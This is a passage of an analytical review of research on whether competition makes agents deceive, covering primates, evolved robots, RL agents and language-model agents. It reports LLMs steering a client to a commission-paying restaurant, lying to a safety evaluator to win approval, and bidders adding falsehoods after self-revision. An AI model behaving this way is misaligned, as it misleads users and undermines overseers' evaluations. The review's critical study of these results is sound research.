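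The model suggests that species that cooperate in more ways should deceive more. McNally and Jackson tested this on 24 primate species, scoring each from 0 to 3 according to whether it forms coalitions, shares food and helps care for others' young. Species with higher scores had significantly more records of deception, after allowing for their evolutionary relationships, the size of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain, and the amount of research on each species. Relative neocortex size had no significant effect of its own.

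That last result is a problem for the view that deception measures intelligence, since earlier work had linked deception to neocortex size. But 24 species are too few to separate several related influences reliably. The records of deception are also almost all anecdotes, and McNally and Jackson call the comparison initial support rather than an authoritative test.

### Robots that misled their rivals

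Selection can also produce misleading signals in machines that begin with random behaviour. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) simulated colonies of ten wheeled robots in a square arena 3 metres wide. Food and poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only when it was on the paper disc beneath one of them. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. Robots could also emit blue light that others could see. Emitting light did not reduce a robot's score, but attracting others to the food put its own place there at risk because only eight robots could feed at once.

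Each robot's network had ten inputs connected directly to three outputs, which controlled its two tracks and its blue light. The researchers evolved 100 colonies at a time for 500 generations and ran each of four treatments 20 times. The robots in a colony were either identical or unrelated, and the researchers chose the parents of the next generation from either the best colonies or the best individuals. For comparison, they evolved other colonies with the lights disabled.

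| Colony members | Selection among | Effect of having lights on colony performance |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Colonies | Better |
| Identical | Individuals | Better |
| Unrelated | Colonies | Better |
| Unrelated | Individuals | Worse |

Identical robots selected as colonies evolved to signal with blue light near the food in 12 of 20 repetitions and near the poison in the other eight. Unrelated robots selected as individuals tended to signal away from the food in all 20 repetitions. Yet in 17 of those 20, robots were still attracted to blue light, so the signals drew rivals to places without food.

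Floreano and colleagues suggest that the deception began with an honest cue. Early robots flashed at random, but as they learned to find food they crowded around it, so there was more blue light there. Robots that followed the light found food sooner. Once robots were attracted to blue light, an individual could benefit by lighting up away from the food. Identical robots in the same arena signalled honestly, which is good evidence that conflicting interests caused the deception.

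Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, examined the process more closely, using unrelated robots and selection among individuals. They measured how much the light revealed about the direction of the food. At each moment they ranked the four quarters of a robot's view from most to least blue light, and recorded how often the food was in each rank. If the food's share of time in rank *q* is *p*(*q*), the information is

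*I* = 1 − *H*/log 4, where *H* = −Σ *p*(*q*) log *p*(*q*).

*I* is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any rank and 1 if it is always in the same one.

When the researchers forced robots to flash at random half the time, the information rose quickly and robots became attracted to the light after nine generations. When they let the flashing evolve, information peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16 and then dropped sharply over the next 30 generations. Robots flashed less often everywhere, but flashing decreased most near the food.

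The deception in the second experiment was therefore mainly concealment. The robots mostly cut back on true signals near the food rather than adding false ones far from it, though their remaining flashes could still mislead a rival. Whether either behaviour would meet primatologists' criteria for tactical deception is a separate question.

Some robots continued to flash near food. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never did so, but 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time, and on average robots were still slightly attracted to blue light. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to weakening selection. As blue light becomes a less reliable sign of food, robots follow it less, so a robot that flashes beside food attracts fewer competitors and is less disadvantaged. Eventually selection is too weak to eliminate the flashing robots that mutation keeps producing.

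To test the role of mutation, the researchers cut its rate a hundredfold halfway through the experiment. Flashing near food fell by a third, but the light revealed just as much as before. With fewer harmful mutations, the robots were better at finding food, and more of them gathered near it. That crowd, which a robot can't easily hide by turning off its own light, made up for the reduced flashing.

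These results show that misleading behaviour can evolve in very simple machines. The robots had no memory apart from a brief trace of having touched food or poison, and they could not represent what a rival believed. But the behaviour came from selection over generations, so the results do not show that agents that learn individually would also develop it.

### Rewarding an agent for shifting beliefs

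Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, trained agents with reinforcement learning and rewarded them directly for misleading others. Their game, Rescue the General, takes place on a grid. Four blue soldiers know where a general is and have to drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier has to find the general and shoot him. One green soldier earns points by harvesting trees. Red can see nearby soldiers' roles, but blue and green must infer them from behaviour. Soldiers can only move and shoot, so they can deceive others only through their actions.

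The researchers' method, Bayesian belief manipulation, rewards an agent for actions that would make an observer less confident of its true role. It assumes that the observer knows how each role tends to behave and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. If the agent is red and takes action *a*, the observer's belief that it is red changes by the factor

ρ = π(*a* | red) / Σ *p*(*z*) π(*a* | *z*).

Here π(*a* | *z*) is the probability that a soldier with role *z* would take the action, *p*(*z*) is the observer's earlier belief that the agent has that role, and the sum covers all three roles. The bonus is −log ρ, which is positive when the action lowers the observer's belief in the agent's true role and negative when the action raises that belief.

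Suppose a blue soldier thinks that another soldier has a 20 per cent chance of being red, 20 per cent green and 60 per cent blue. In this situation, a green soldier would walk towards a tree 60 per cent of the time, and a red or blue one 10 per cent of the time. If the other soldier is red and walks towards the tree, ρ is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Blue's belief that it is red falls from 20 to 10 per cent, and red earns a bonus of 0.69. A red soldier would shoot towards the general half the time, and a green or blue one 5 per cent of the time. If the red soldier does this instead, blue's belief rises to 71 per cent and red loses 1.27.

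The agent can't see what the observer has seen, so a second network learns to predict what the observer would expect of the agent in each role. This is second-order theory of mind. Aitchison and colleagues go no further than this because de Weerd and colleagues had found little benefit in higher orders. The second network only calculates the bonus during training, and the trained agent plays without it.

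Four sets of agents trained with the bonus for red and four trained without it. The bonus supplied about a quarter of red's reward. At the end of training, blue assigned an average probability of 0.617 to players' true roles when red had the bonus and 0.707 when it did not. Guessing from team sizes alone would have scored 0.659. Red's deceptive play therefore seems to have made blue worse at identifying roles than if it had ignored everyone's behaviour, although the margins of error (0.08 and 0.07) overlap.

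The bonus helped red much less in the game itself. Red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, where a loss is −10, running out of time is 5 and a win is 10. The difference is statistically significant but appeared only at the end of training, and red must still have lost more than four games in five. The bonus trains red to lower its opponent's confidence, which is evidently a different skill from winning.

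Because the researchers rewarded deception directly, red's behaviour can't count as emergent. Red did not learn to deceive in the runs without the bonus, which are more relevant to the Machiavellian hypothesis. Either deception was worth little to red in this game or it was too hard to discover. Green, however, became steadily more misleading about its role without being rewarded for it. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had begun to pass itself off as green, making blue hostile to anyone who looked green. If so, green was hiding its role to avoid being shot, but nobody tested whether the disguise helped it survive.

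### Deceiving a learner through its rewards

The deceivers described so far changed what their rivals saw, and Chelărescu considers agents that can also change what others are rewarded for. In some recent systems, agents can give one another rewards, which the recipient's learning algorithm adds to those from the environment. Researchers introduced these rewards to promote cooperation, but an agent could also use them to teach a rival to act against its own interests.

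His main example is Harvest, a game in which agents collect apples that grow back faster when there are more apples nearby. If everyone picks too many, the supply collapses. Gifts can teach agents restraint, which benefits everyone. But an agent with an unlimited supply of gifts could also reward the others for exploring less and keep most of the apples for itself. The policy its victims learn could persist after the gifts stop, at least until they learn a better one, whereas a bluff has to work again in every hand.

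This may not always be deception. If gifts count as reward, a recipient that gives up its apples in exchange for enough gifts gains reward overall. Chelărescu counts an agent as deceptive if it hides its intentions or persuades others that a poor strategy is in their best interest. By that definition, the clearest case would be an agent that gave its rivals gifts until they stopped looking for apples, and then stopped giving.

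Taking gifts out of the giver's own reward should limit the danger, because the giver then benefits only if it gains more from the victim's behaviour than it gives away. Chelărescu reports that in one set of experiments gifts promoted cooperation best under this rule. He also proposes letting agents refuse gifts from givers with bad reputations.

Other defences seem weaker. One is to give an agent repeated chances to cheat and assume that if caught once it will always cheat. Chelărescu objects that such traps would be unethical. They would also be unreliable with agents that keep learning, since an agent could start cheating after the tests ended. Another defence is to punish agents that gain an unfair advantage, but this requires others to tell whether the advantage came from deceit or skill.

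The review reports no new experiments, and the studies it cites mostly mention exploitation as a risk. Many of them train groups of identical or very similar agents, so a learner has little experience of a giver with opposed interests. The studies show that agents can strongly influence one another's learning, but not that competition leads agents to discover this kind of manipulation for themselves.

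## Language-model agents under competitive pressure

The robots that evolved misleading lights began by flashing at random, so their deception had to come from selection. A language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing, including sales talk, alibis and stories about liars, so it can deceive before it has competed with anyone. Researchers therefore need to find out whether competition makes it deceive more often or more successfully.

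Competition can change a language model's behavior in two ways. An algorithm can update the model's weights, in which case the model learns in the same sense as the agents discussed so far. Researchers can also leave the weights fixed and add a record of earlier rounds to the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. The model can adapt to this record, but the change disappears when the record is deleted.

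### Baselines from prompted models

In *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, Pham (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 each play two games against a model from another family. Pham only prompted the models and did not test whether competing made them deceive more, so the results are a baseline.

In one game, the model plays Maya, a consultant who recommends a restaurant to a tourist called Alex. Alex wants authentic Hawaiian food. Maya knows that one restaurant serves it and that the other is overpriced but pays her a 20 per cent commission. In one setting, Alex trusted Maya fully and both remembered past consultations. When the prompt in this setting told Maya to balance her business needs against her client's satisfaction, Claude recommended the overpriced restaurant in 85 per cent of trials. When Alex trusted her less, the other three models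 recommended it in at most half of trials. Alex nearly always followed the bad advice.

In the other game, a second model evaluates the first for safety. The first model's prompt describes it as misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with human welfare. A model that confesses gets 5 points if the evaluator approves it and 0 if not. A model that deceives the evaluator gets 15 points if approved and loses 10 if not. All four models chose deception every time, even when the prompt left the choice to them.

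This result is weak evidence of the models' inclinations. Even if a confession were certain to earn 5 points, deception would earn more on average whenever it had more than a 60 per cent chance of working, and for three of the models it always worked. The prompt also described the model as a capable liar that put its own deployment above human welfare. It forbade the model to reveal whether it was confessing or deceiving until the evaluator had decided, so a model that followed its instructions could hardly confess.

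Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, used a less leading set-up, with 1,100 games of a text version of *Among Us*. Crewmates carry out tasks while a secret minority of impostors try to kill them. When someone reports a body, the survivors talk and then vote on whom to eject. Llama 3.2 played every role from a prompt, with no change to its weights. The game gave impostors a reason to deceive, but they were not instructed to.

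The researchers used Gemini to classify what the players said. Of the utterances it labelled deceptive, 91.2 per cent were equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal wording that avoids a plain falsehood. Another 2.2 per cent were outright lies, and 0.7 per cent left out something relevant. None of the three significantly predicted who won.

Equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections, and Milkowski and Weninger attribute this to social pressure. But an ejection always follows a discussion in which every surviving player speaks, so games with more ejections also contain more talk of every kind. Gemini also detected equivocation among crewmates, who have no role to hide, so some of it was probably ordinary vagueness.

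Impostors won more often than crewmates, but they could win by killing until the two sides were equal in number, so they may have had little need to persuade anyone. The games also used Llama 3.2, a model from 2024, and a stronger model might tell more outright lies. Still, the games show that a model with a motive to lie may mostly equivocate and gain no measurable advantage from it.

### Bidding for contracts

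Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) went further in *Evolving Deception* by letting models revise their strategies after competing. They wrote 50 scenarios in which two bidders compete for a client's contract. In one, a clothing brand wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and a senior one needs 10 days but would charge $6,500, so neither can truthfully promise to meet both limits.

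Each bidder sees its own true abilities, costs and timetable. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders claim. An auditor, also GPT-4o, compares every statement with the truth and counts the falsehoods without telling the client. Two people checked 50 sessions. The client's choices matched theirs 96 per cent of the time, and the auditor also agreed well with them about which turns were deceptive.

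What Ying and colleagues call self-evolution changes only the bidder's prompt. After a session, the bidder reads the record and the client's feedback, writes down why it won or lost, and rewrites its own instructions. The researchers allowed just one revision. The table shows the results for bidders whose instructions did not mention deception.

| Model | Bids won, before → after | Sessions with a falsehood | Turns with a falsehood |
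|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |

All six models won more often and deceived in more turns after the revision. But competition hardly created the deception, since at least 84 per cent of sessions already contained a falsehood before the revision. At most, competition led the bidders to deceive in more turns.

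It is also unclear whether the additional deception won the contracts. In a parallel experiment where the instructions allowed bidders to misrepresent themselves, GPT-5 deceived in 78 per cent of turns before revising its instructions and won 8 per cent of bids. Without that permission, but after revising its instructions, it deceived in the same 78 per cent of turns and won 48 per cent of bids. Something else must have improved, such as which falsehoods it told or how well it addressed the client's requirements.

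The win rates before revision are also hard to interpret. The client's instructions require it to name one of the two bidders, so their win rates should add to 100 per cent, as they do in a separate experiment where the bidders debated over several turns. But the "before" figures are the same as those from an experiment in which each bidder spoke only once, where GPT-5's win rates were 6 per cent as first bidder and 4 per cent as second. The paper does not explain what happened in the other 90 per cent of sessions. When there is only one turn, its formulas also make the share of sessions with a falsehood equal to the share of turns with one, but GPT-5's figures are 94 and 64 per cent respectively.

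If the client picked a winner every time, the average bidder would win half its bids. GPT-5's 48 per cent after the revision would then be about average, and the paper's most dramatic comparison would depend on an unexplained baseline.

Ying and colleagues also describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once nearly everyone uses it, a rare individual that does something else cannot do better and spread. Testing this would require a population of deceptive bidders, a few honest ones added to it, and a rule that lets successful strategies multiply. McNally and Jackson made this kind of calculation for their cooperators and deceivers. Ying and colleagues revised one bidder's instructions once, so they did not test stability.

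The paper subtitled "When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins" reports an attempt to steer the revision with advice. Gemini, Kimi and Qwen bid in 10 scenarios with permission to deceive. Some agents were encouraged to deceive, and others were advised not to lie because it would ruin their reputation. Kimi won 90 per cent of its bids after advice to deceive, but Gemini won every bid after advice not to lie. Taken at face value, these results contradict the subtitle.

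However, the bidders given the honest advice still made false claims. The auditor found falsehoods in only about 40 per cent of their turns, but it counted 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session for Gemini and Kimi, compared with about 3.7 after a revision without advice. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as a sign of greater rhetorical effort, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. The experiment therefore can't show whether honesty or deception works better.

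The deceptive advice seemed to produce strategies that worked in more scenarios. After revising its instructions in one scenario, Qwen won all nine unfamiliar ones with the deceptive advice and 67 per cent with the honest advice. Nine scenarios are few, but the result is plausible because a false promise to meet every requirement works on any client who can't check it, whereas a truthful bid depends on what the bidder can do.

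The arena removes the usual limits on such promises. The client is instructed to check whether each bidder explicitly promised to meet the requirements, but never finds out whether the winner delivered. In the recommendation-letter example, the professor could not recommend everyone because the employer knew how often the letters were false. An arena where the client hired the same bidders repeatedly and remembered which ones had missed their deadlines would be a much better test of whether competition favours deception.

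### Training on what an audience prefers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did update model weights. They trained two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

For each item, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini then played 20 customers, voters or readers with different personalities, who commented on both messages and chose one. The simpler of two training methods made the model more likely to produce the message that the majority preferred. The other method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. The competing messages therefore came from the same model, and no rival learned to answer its claims.

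After training, El and Zou compared each model with its original version on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to look for misleading content. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean that training made no difference to the audience.

| Task | Model | Win rate over original model | Misleading messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
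| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although nobody rewarded the models specifically for misleading anyone. This result comes closer to emergent deception than the bidding experiment does. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in their campaign statements and encouraged harmful behaviour slightly more often in their social media posts.

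The effects are smaller than the paper's headline figures suggest. The abstract reports a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing alongside a 6.3 per cent increase in sales. Deceptive pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of Llama's pitches, or about three more in 1,024. The two headline figures also come from different training methods. The simpler method produced the 6.3-point sales gain, and deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7 per cent under that method. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

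Misrepresentation can't explain most of the success in sales. Even if every misleading pitch from the trained Llama model had won because of its falsehood, and all its other pitches had won half the time, the model would have won only 51.3 per cent of comparisons, not 55.9. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from pitches that GPT-4o did not flag as misleading. El and Zou also showed pairs of pitches to people, who preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases. This shows that its pitches were more attractive, but not that they deceived anyone.

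Some of the falsehoods may be errors. One article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. That change is unlikely to have attracted more readers. A better candidate for functional deception is a claim that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which could help sell the case. The product description didn't mention silicone.

The study also lacks a control for the effect of further training itself. Fine-tuning a small model on its own output could make it less accurate whichever messages the researchers selected. The simpler method increased the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent but left its win rate almost unchanged at 50.1 per cent, so the falsehoods in that case brought almost no competitive benefit. Training another copy on messages chosen at random would show how much of the increase came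 from selecting winners.

### Rewarding wins in hidden-role games

Deception has a clearer purpose in hidden-role games than in advertising, because the minority must mislead the majority to survive. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, tested whether reinforcement learning could teach models to play six such games. They updated one player's weights and kept the others fixed. The learner alternated between honest and adversarial roles and received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise.

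This reward did not reliably improve play. In Werewolf, where hidden wolves try to avoid elimination, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 during training but ended at about 0.38. In One Night Werewolf, a shorter version, the reward ended close to where it started. In Avalon, it rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 but averaged only about 0.25 over all of training. Results were best in Secret Hitler, where the reward ended at about 0.63. Elections and policy votes in that game leave fairly clear evidence of who is on which side.

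Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to the reward. A game contains many statements and votes by several players, but the learner gets only a single reward at the end. A wolf that lies well may lose because its partner makes a mistake, and the algorithm will then discourage the lie along with everything else the wolf did. The same problem is smaller in poker, where a hand contains only a few decisions and programs play enormous numbers of hands.

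Rewarding models for a narrower skill, identifying the other players' hidden sides from a transcript, worked better. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from about 55 to 78 per cent in Avalon and from 46 to 65 per cent in Werewolf. Under Avalon's usual rules, around 60 per cent of players are good, so a model could score roughly that by calling everyone good. Three other models reached only 69 to 71 per cent in Avalon, not far above that baseline.

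Better evidence is that the improvement grew during a game. In Werewolf, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score for identifying the wolves from about 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day, and from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third. The trained model evidently made better use of what the players had said and done. But it was trained to make predictions that were checked against known answers, so the result doesn't show that a competitor would learn to read its rivals by trying to beat them.

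The models also learned to influence votes when the researchers rewarded them for changing other players' decisions, though this result depended more on the reward definition and game setup. Influence doesn't have to involve deception, since an honest villager also has to persuade others to vote against a wolf. A wolf's deception isn't emergent either when it learns to redirect votes under this reward, because the researchers have rewarded something very close to deception.

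Zhang and colleagues report that combining the rewards for reading and influence, and training all the players on one side together, improved play in complete games. Some of the work seems preliminary, as they describe one model's Avalon results as a placeholder until a stable run finishes. Still, the contrast between the two kinds of reward is a problem for the simplest version of the Machiavellian hypothesis, because competition may create a strong reason to become socially clever while giving a learner too little information about which behaviour helped it win.

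### Deceivers and targets that both learn

In the weight-updating experiments described so far, the audience or the other players stayed fixed, so they could not get better at detecting deception. Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) updated the weights on both sides in *CONSCIENTIA*. They placed 150 Blue agents and 100 Red agents in a simplified simulation of New York City. Blue agents try to reach a destination while avoiding billboards. Red agents try to talk them into passing the billboards, and Blue agents don't know who is Red.

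All the agents began as copies of Qwen3-4B and went through ten generations of training. In each generation, the researchers labelled behaviour as desirable or undesirable, used a larger model to generate more examples, and trained the agents to produce more desirable behaviour and less undesirable behaviour. The agents therefore learned from the larger model as well as from their own encounters.

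Blue agents reached their destinations in 46.0 per cent of cases before training and 57.3 per cent in the last generation. Even in the eighth generation, when they were safest, 70.7 per cent visited a billboard. Red agents' influence remained high but fell slightly in generations when Blue agents did better. So an incentive to mislead and repeated training did not make the deceivers steadily more successful.

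Blue agents were most vulnerable to repeated persuasion. In every generation, they rejected more than 90 per cent of Red agents' suggestions to go to a billboard. But in a later analysis of 1,500 journeys, Blue agents that rejected the first such suggestion still ended up at a billboard 84.6 per cent of the time. Overall, Blue agents visited a billboard in 56.6 per cent of cases when they met a Red agent once, and in 94.8 per cent when they had several such meetings.

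These figures probably overstate how persuasive the Red agents were. Sinha and colleagues count a Blue agent as "conned" if it visits any billboard, for whatever reason. An agent that gets lost will pass more billboards and meet more Red agents, even if it ignores what they say. Running the simulation without Red agents would show how many visits happen by accident. Three language models also rated how well agents resisted manipulation in the conversations, but they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so their ratings don't settle the question.

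It is also unclear whether there was an arms race, because the researchers measured Red agents' influence only on Blue agents of the same generation. Matches between generations, like those Nolfi and Floreano used for their robots, would help settle this. If the final Red agents misled the original Blue agents much more often than the original Red agents had, competition would have made them better deceivers, even though the improvement barely showed against their current opponents.

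## Judging trained agents by the criteria for tactical deception in primates

Primatologists have argued for decades about what counts as deception in animals. Their criteria are also useful for judging trained agents, because people use words such as "bluff" and "lie" for behaviour with very different causes.

### An act that another animal misreads

In 1985 Byrne and Whiten described a baboon that was running from an aggressive pursuer. It suddenly stared at the horizon in the alert posture that baboons normally use when they have spotted a predator or a neighbouring group, although there was nothing there. The pursuer stopped to look as well and never resumed the chase.

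They called this tactical deception. The definition, which Whiten and Byrne (1988) repeat in *Tactical deception in primates*, has four parts that an observer can check:

1. The act belongs to the animal's normal repertoire.
2. The animal usually performs it honestly, and only rarely in the misleading context.
3. Another individual, familiar with the actor, is likely to misread the act.
4. The misreading benefits the actor.

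The first two parts exclude camouflage and mimicry, which an animal can't switch on and off. The word "familiar" matters because members of a group recognise one another, so an animal that gives false signals too often will be ignored and perhaps lose its allies. None of the four parts requires the actor to intend anything.

Whiten and Byrne sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists, collected 75 records and sorted them into 13 kinds by what each act achieved. In one kind, the animal directs trouble towards a third party, whom they call the fall guy. For example, a young male macaque was eating wheat when the group's second-ranking male came within 3 metres of him. The young male attacked a female feeding nearby, the older male joined the chase, and the young male ate for another half a minute. The observer had seen this type of behaviour more than 50 times in 27 years.

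### Evidence for intention

Byrne and Whiten later distinguished levels of tactical deception, which Overduin-de Vries, Spruijt and colleagues (2015) describe in *Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour*. At level 1, an animal misleads a competitor by using an act in an unusual context, perhaps only because this has worked before. At level 1.5, it also understands what others can see. At level 2, it tries to change what another animal knows.

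The standing objection is that learning by reward explains most cases without the higher levels. One female baboon groomed a male until he lolled back, then snatched the antelope carcass he had been guarding. She may have planned this, or she may have groomed him because she couldn't get the meat and then taken her chance when his attention wandered. Whiten and Byrne call the second explanation "blind opportunism" and suggest looking for details that only a plan would explain, such as grooming him under the chin, which would make him lean back.

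They concluded that most of their records showed deceit but did not establish whether the animal represented anyone's state of mind. A larger catalogue, analysed in *Cognitive Evolution in Primates*, linked the records that implied such representation with the great apes. Many researchers remained unconvinced, and *Detecting Animal Deception* (2015) cites many on both sides. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* points out that, as another alternative to mind-reading, an animal could work out what it would do in another's place without assuming anything about the other's mind.

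Overduin-de Vries and colleagues show how to test the rival explanations. Low-ranking macaques often mate away from the alpha male, and the researchers listed six strategies that could produce this, from meeting at the edge of the group to taking a detour to a hiding place when the alpha male was watching. They then put screens in the enclosures of four groups and moved them most days so that the monkeys couldn't learn one safe spot. Only 14 of 965 sexual interactions took place near a screen, six on the side hidden from the alpha male and eight on the side he could see. Instead, couples moved farther away from him than usual. They could have learned to do this through reward alone, so the researchers placed the behaviour at level 1. However, in an earlier experiment on food, long-tailed macaques had taken account of what others could see, so an animal may have an ability and not use it.

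Another approach is to argue for intention by ruling out other explanations. In *Catch me if you can*, D'Isa, Parsons and colleagues (2024) filmed wild mice in baited boxes with only one entrance. In 21 of 143 encounters, a black-striped mouse hid beside the entrance, usually let the newcomer run past, and slipped out behind it. The first escapes came before any fight in the boxes, so the mice can't have learned the trick from fights there. They could have learned it in burrows, but D'Isa and colleagues think this unlikely because most burrows of these mice have several entrances. They reject both instinct and conditioning, and call the behaviour highly suggestive of intentional deception.

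This argument can't work for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Reward has shaped everything such an agent does, including any use it makes of its rivals' beliefs, so finding that it learned a trick through reward doesn't count against intention. We should instead look at which features of the situation the trained policy responds to. *Tactical deception in cephalopods* suggests a usable criterion: whether a deceiver adapts to the observer's identity, perspective or apparent goals.

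### A definition for agents in games

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, define deception by how agents would behave if conditions changed. A structural causal game is a diagram showing which events in a game cause which others and what each player can observe. A researcher can use it to work out what the players would do if they knew something more, or if an action had a different effect. In this definition, a signaller deceives a target about a claim if three conditions hold:

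1. The signaller intends to bring about the target's decision.
2. The target believes the claim, and it is false.
3. The signaller does not believe it.

Their main example is a war game. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It can defend or retreat, and the target then decides whether to attack. The target gains 1 by attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. The signaller gains 2 if it is not attacked, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. In one Nash equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat.

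Under this definition, a player believes a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim was true and would have acted differently had it known the claim was false. At this equilibrium the target never attacks, just as if it knew the signaller was strong, but it would attack if it knew the signaller was weak. The target therefore believes that the signaller is strong, and this belief is false when the signaller is weak.

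We can test whether an agent intended an effect by guaranteeing that effect and checking whether the agent still has a reason to act as it did. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) describes this as asking whether the agent would then mind switching to another policy. For example, suppose a weak signaller earns 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, because a retreat provokes an attack. If the target were never going to attack, defending would still earn 2, but retreating would earn 3. The signaller would then retreat, so its reason for defending must have been to prevent the attack.

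The definition excludes honest mistakes. A tennis umpire who wrongly believes a ball was in and calls it in has not deceived the player. A submarine crew that sends the true position of a minefield has not deceived the recipient if the message is garbled on the way.

But "intends" means less here than it does at level 2. Ward and colleagues require the signaller to intend the target's decision, which an agent can do without representing the target's beliefs. A baboon that had learned that staring at the horizon ends chases would meet this requirement, since it would have no reason to stare if the chase were about to end anyway. The third condition is also easy to meet. The signaller counts as not believing that it is strong because it defends whether it is strong or weak, but an agent that had never checked its own strength would count too. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may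 not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions.

### Six cases

The table applies both sets of criteria to behaviour from the training experiments. The three columns after the case cover the primate definition, and the last two cover the definition for causal games.

| Case | Normally honest act | Another misreads it | Actor benefits | Actor intends the other's decision | False belief that the actor does not share |
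|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forts in hide-and-seek | Fails | Fails | Met | Untested | Fails |
| Equilibrium bluffing in poker | Met | Partly met | Met | Unclear | Fails on a strict reading |
| Robots that hide food signals | Fails for an individual robot | Partly met | Met | Fails for an individual robot | Untested |
| Agents rewarded for manipulating beliefs | Partly met | Probably met | Weakly met | Untested | Untested |
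| Language models that frame an innocent player | Met | Untested | Untested | Untested | Actor's half met, target's half untested |
| Bidding agents | Doubtful | Probably met | Untested | Untested | Actor's half met, target's half untested |

None of the six clearly meets every criterion. Hide-and-seek meets them least well, although Whiten and Byrne count some concealment as deception. In one of their records, a female baboon took 20 minutes to move 2 metres to a place behind a rock, where she groomed a young male. Her group's leader could see her back but probably not what she was doing, so he could misread the scene. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, a seeker outside a locked fort has nothing to misread, and hiders build forts routinely.

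Poker is harder to classify. Most bets are honest at equilibrium, and bluffing raises the bettor's average winnings, but the opponent calls some bets, which it would not do if it knew that the bettor held the better hand. The intention test gives no clear answer either. Against an equilibrium opponent, a bluff earns the same as a check, so the bettor has no reason to prefer bluffing even before the result is guaranteed. The war game avoids both problems because its target never attacks a defender and its weak signaller strictly gains by defending.

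Whether the poker opponent misreads a bluff depends on what bets mean among these players. *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (2016) proposes a definition of deception that takes account of the population in which the signalling happens. If all the players bluff at the equilibrium rate and know this, they correctly take a bet to mean that the bettor probably has a strong hand. A bluff can then lead an opponent to the wrong decision in one hand even though the opponent understands what bets generally mean.

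Whether the robots meet the criteria depends on whether the actor is the individual robot or its lineage. An individual robot's connections are fixed, so it can't change its signalling when the consequences change, but its lineage can, as the difference between identical and unrelated robots showed. Mostly its ancestors, rather than the robot itself, used the signal honestly. The robots also deceived mainly by concealment, so rivals had few false signals to misread.

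The soldiers in Rescue the General more plausibly have an honest repertoire. Aitchison and colleagues used one network to produce a policy for each of the three roles, so the network that makes a red soldier walk towards a tree also controls green soldiers, which are rewarded for collecting wood. The bonus they used in training also depends on what an observer knows. Shooting towards the general gives red away only if blue knows that red can see the general, so the training should favour sensitivity to what blue can see. Nobody varied what blue could see to test whether the trained soldiers had acquired this sensitivity.

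The Werewolf case comes from He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They rewarded Qwen3 models for winning three hidden-role games, and the models became more likely to accuse players they knew to be innocent. Another language model labelled the speeches without being told which version of the player had made them or who had won, and the researchers kept a label only if its supporting quotation appeared word for word in the speech. This is reasonable evidence that the accusations occurred and that the wolf knew they were false. It doesn't show that an accusation changed a vote, which would make the villager a fall guy like the female macaque.

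Ying and colleagues define deception in their bidding agents as behaviour that intentionally misleads others, but their auditor counts only false claims. The bidders knew their own limits, so they could lie. Yet most sessions contained a falsehood, so it is doubtful that the false claims were departures from normally honest bidding.

### An experiment on framing

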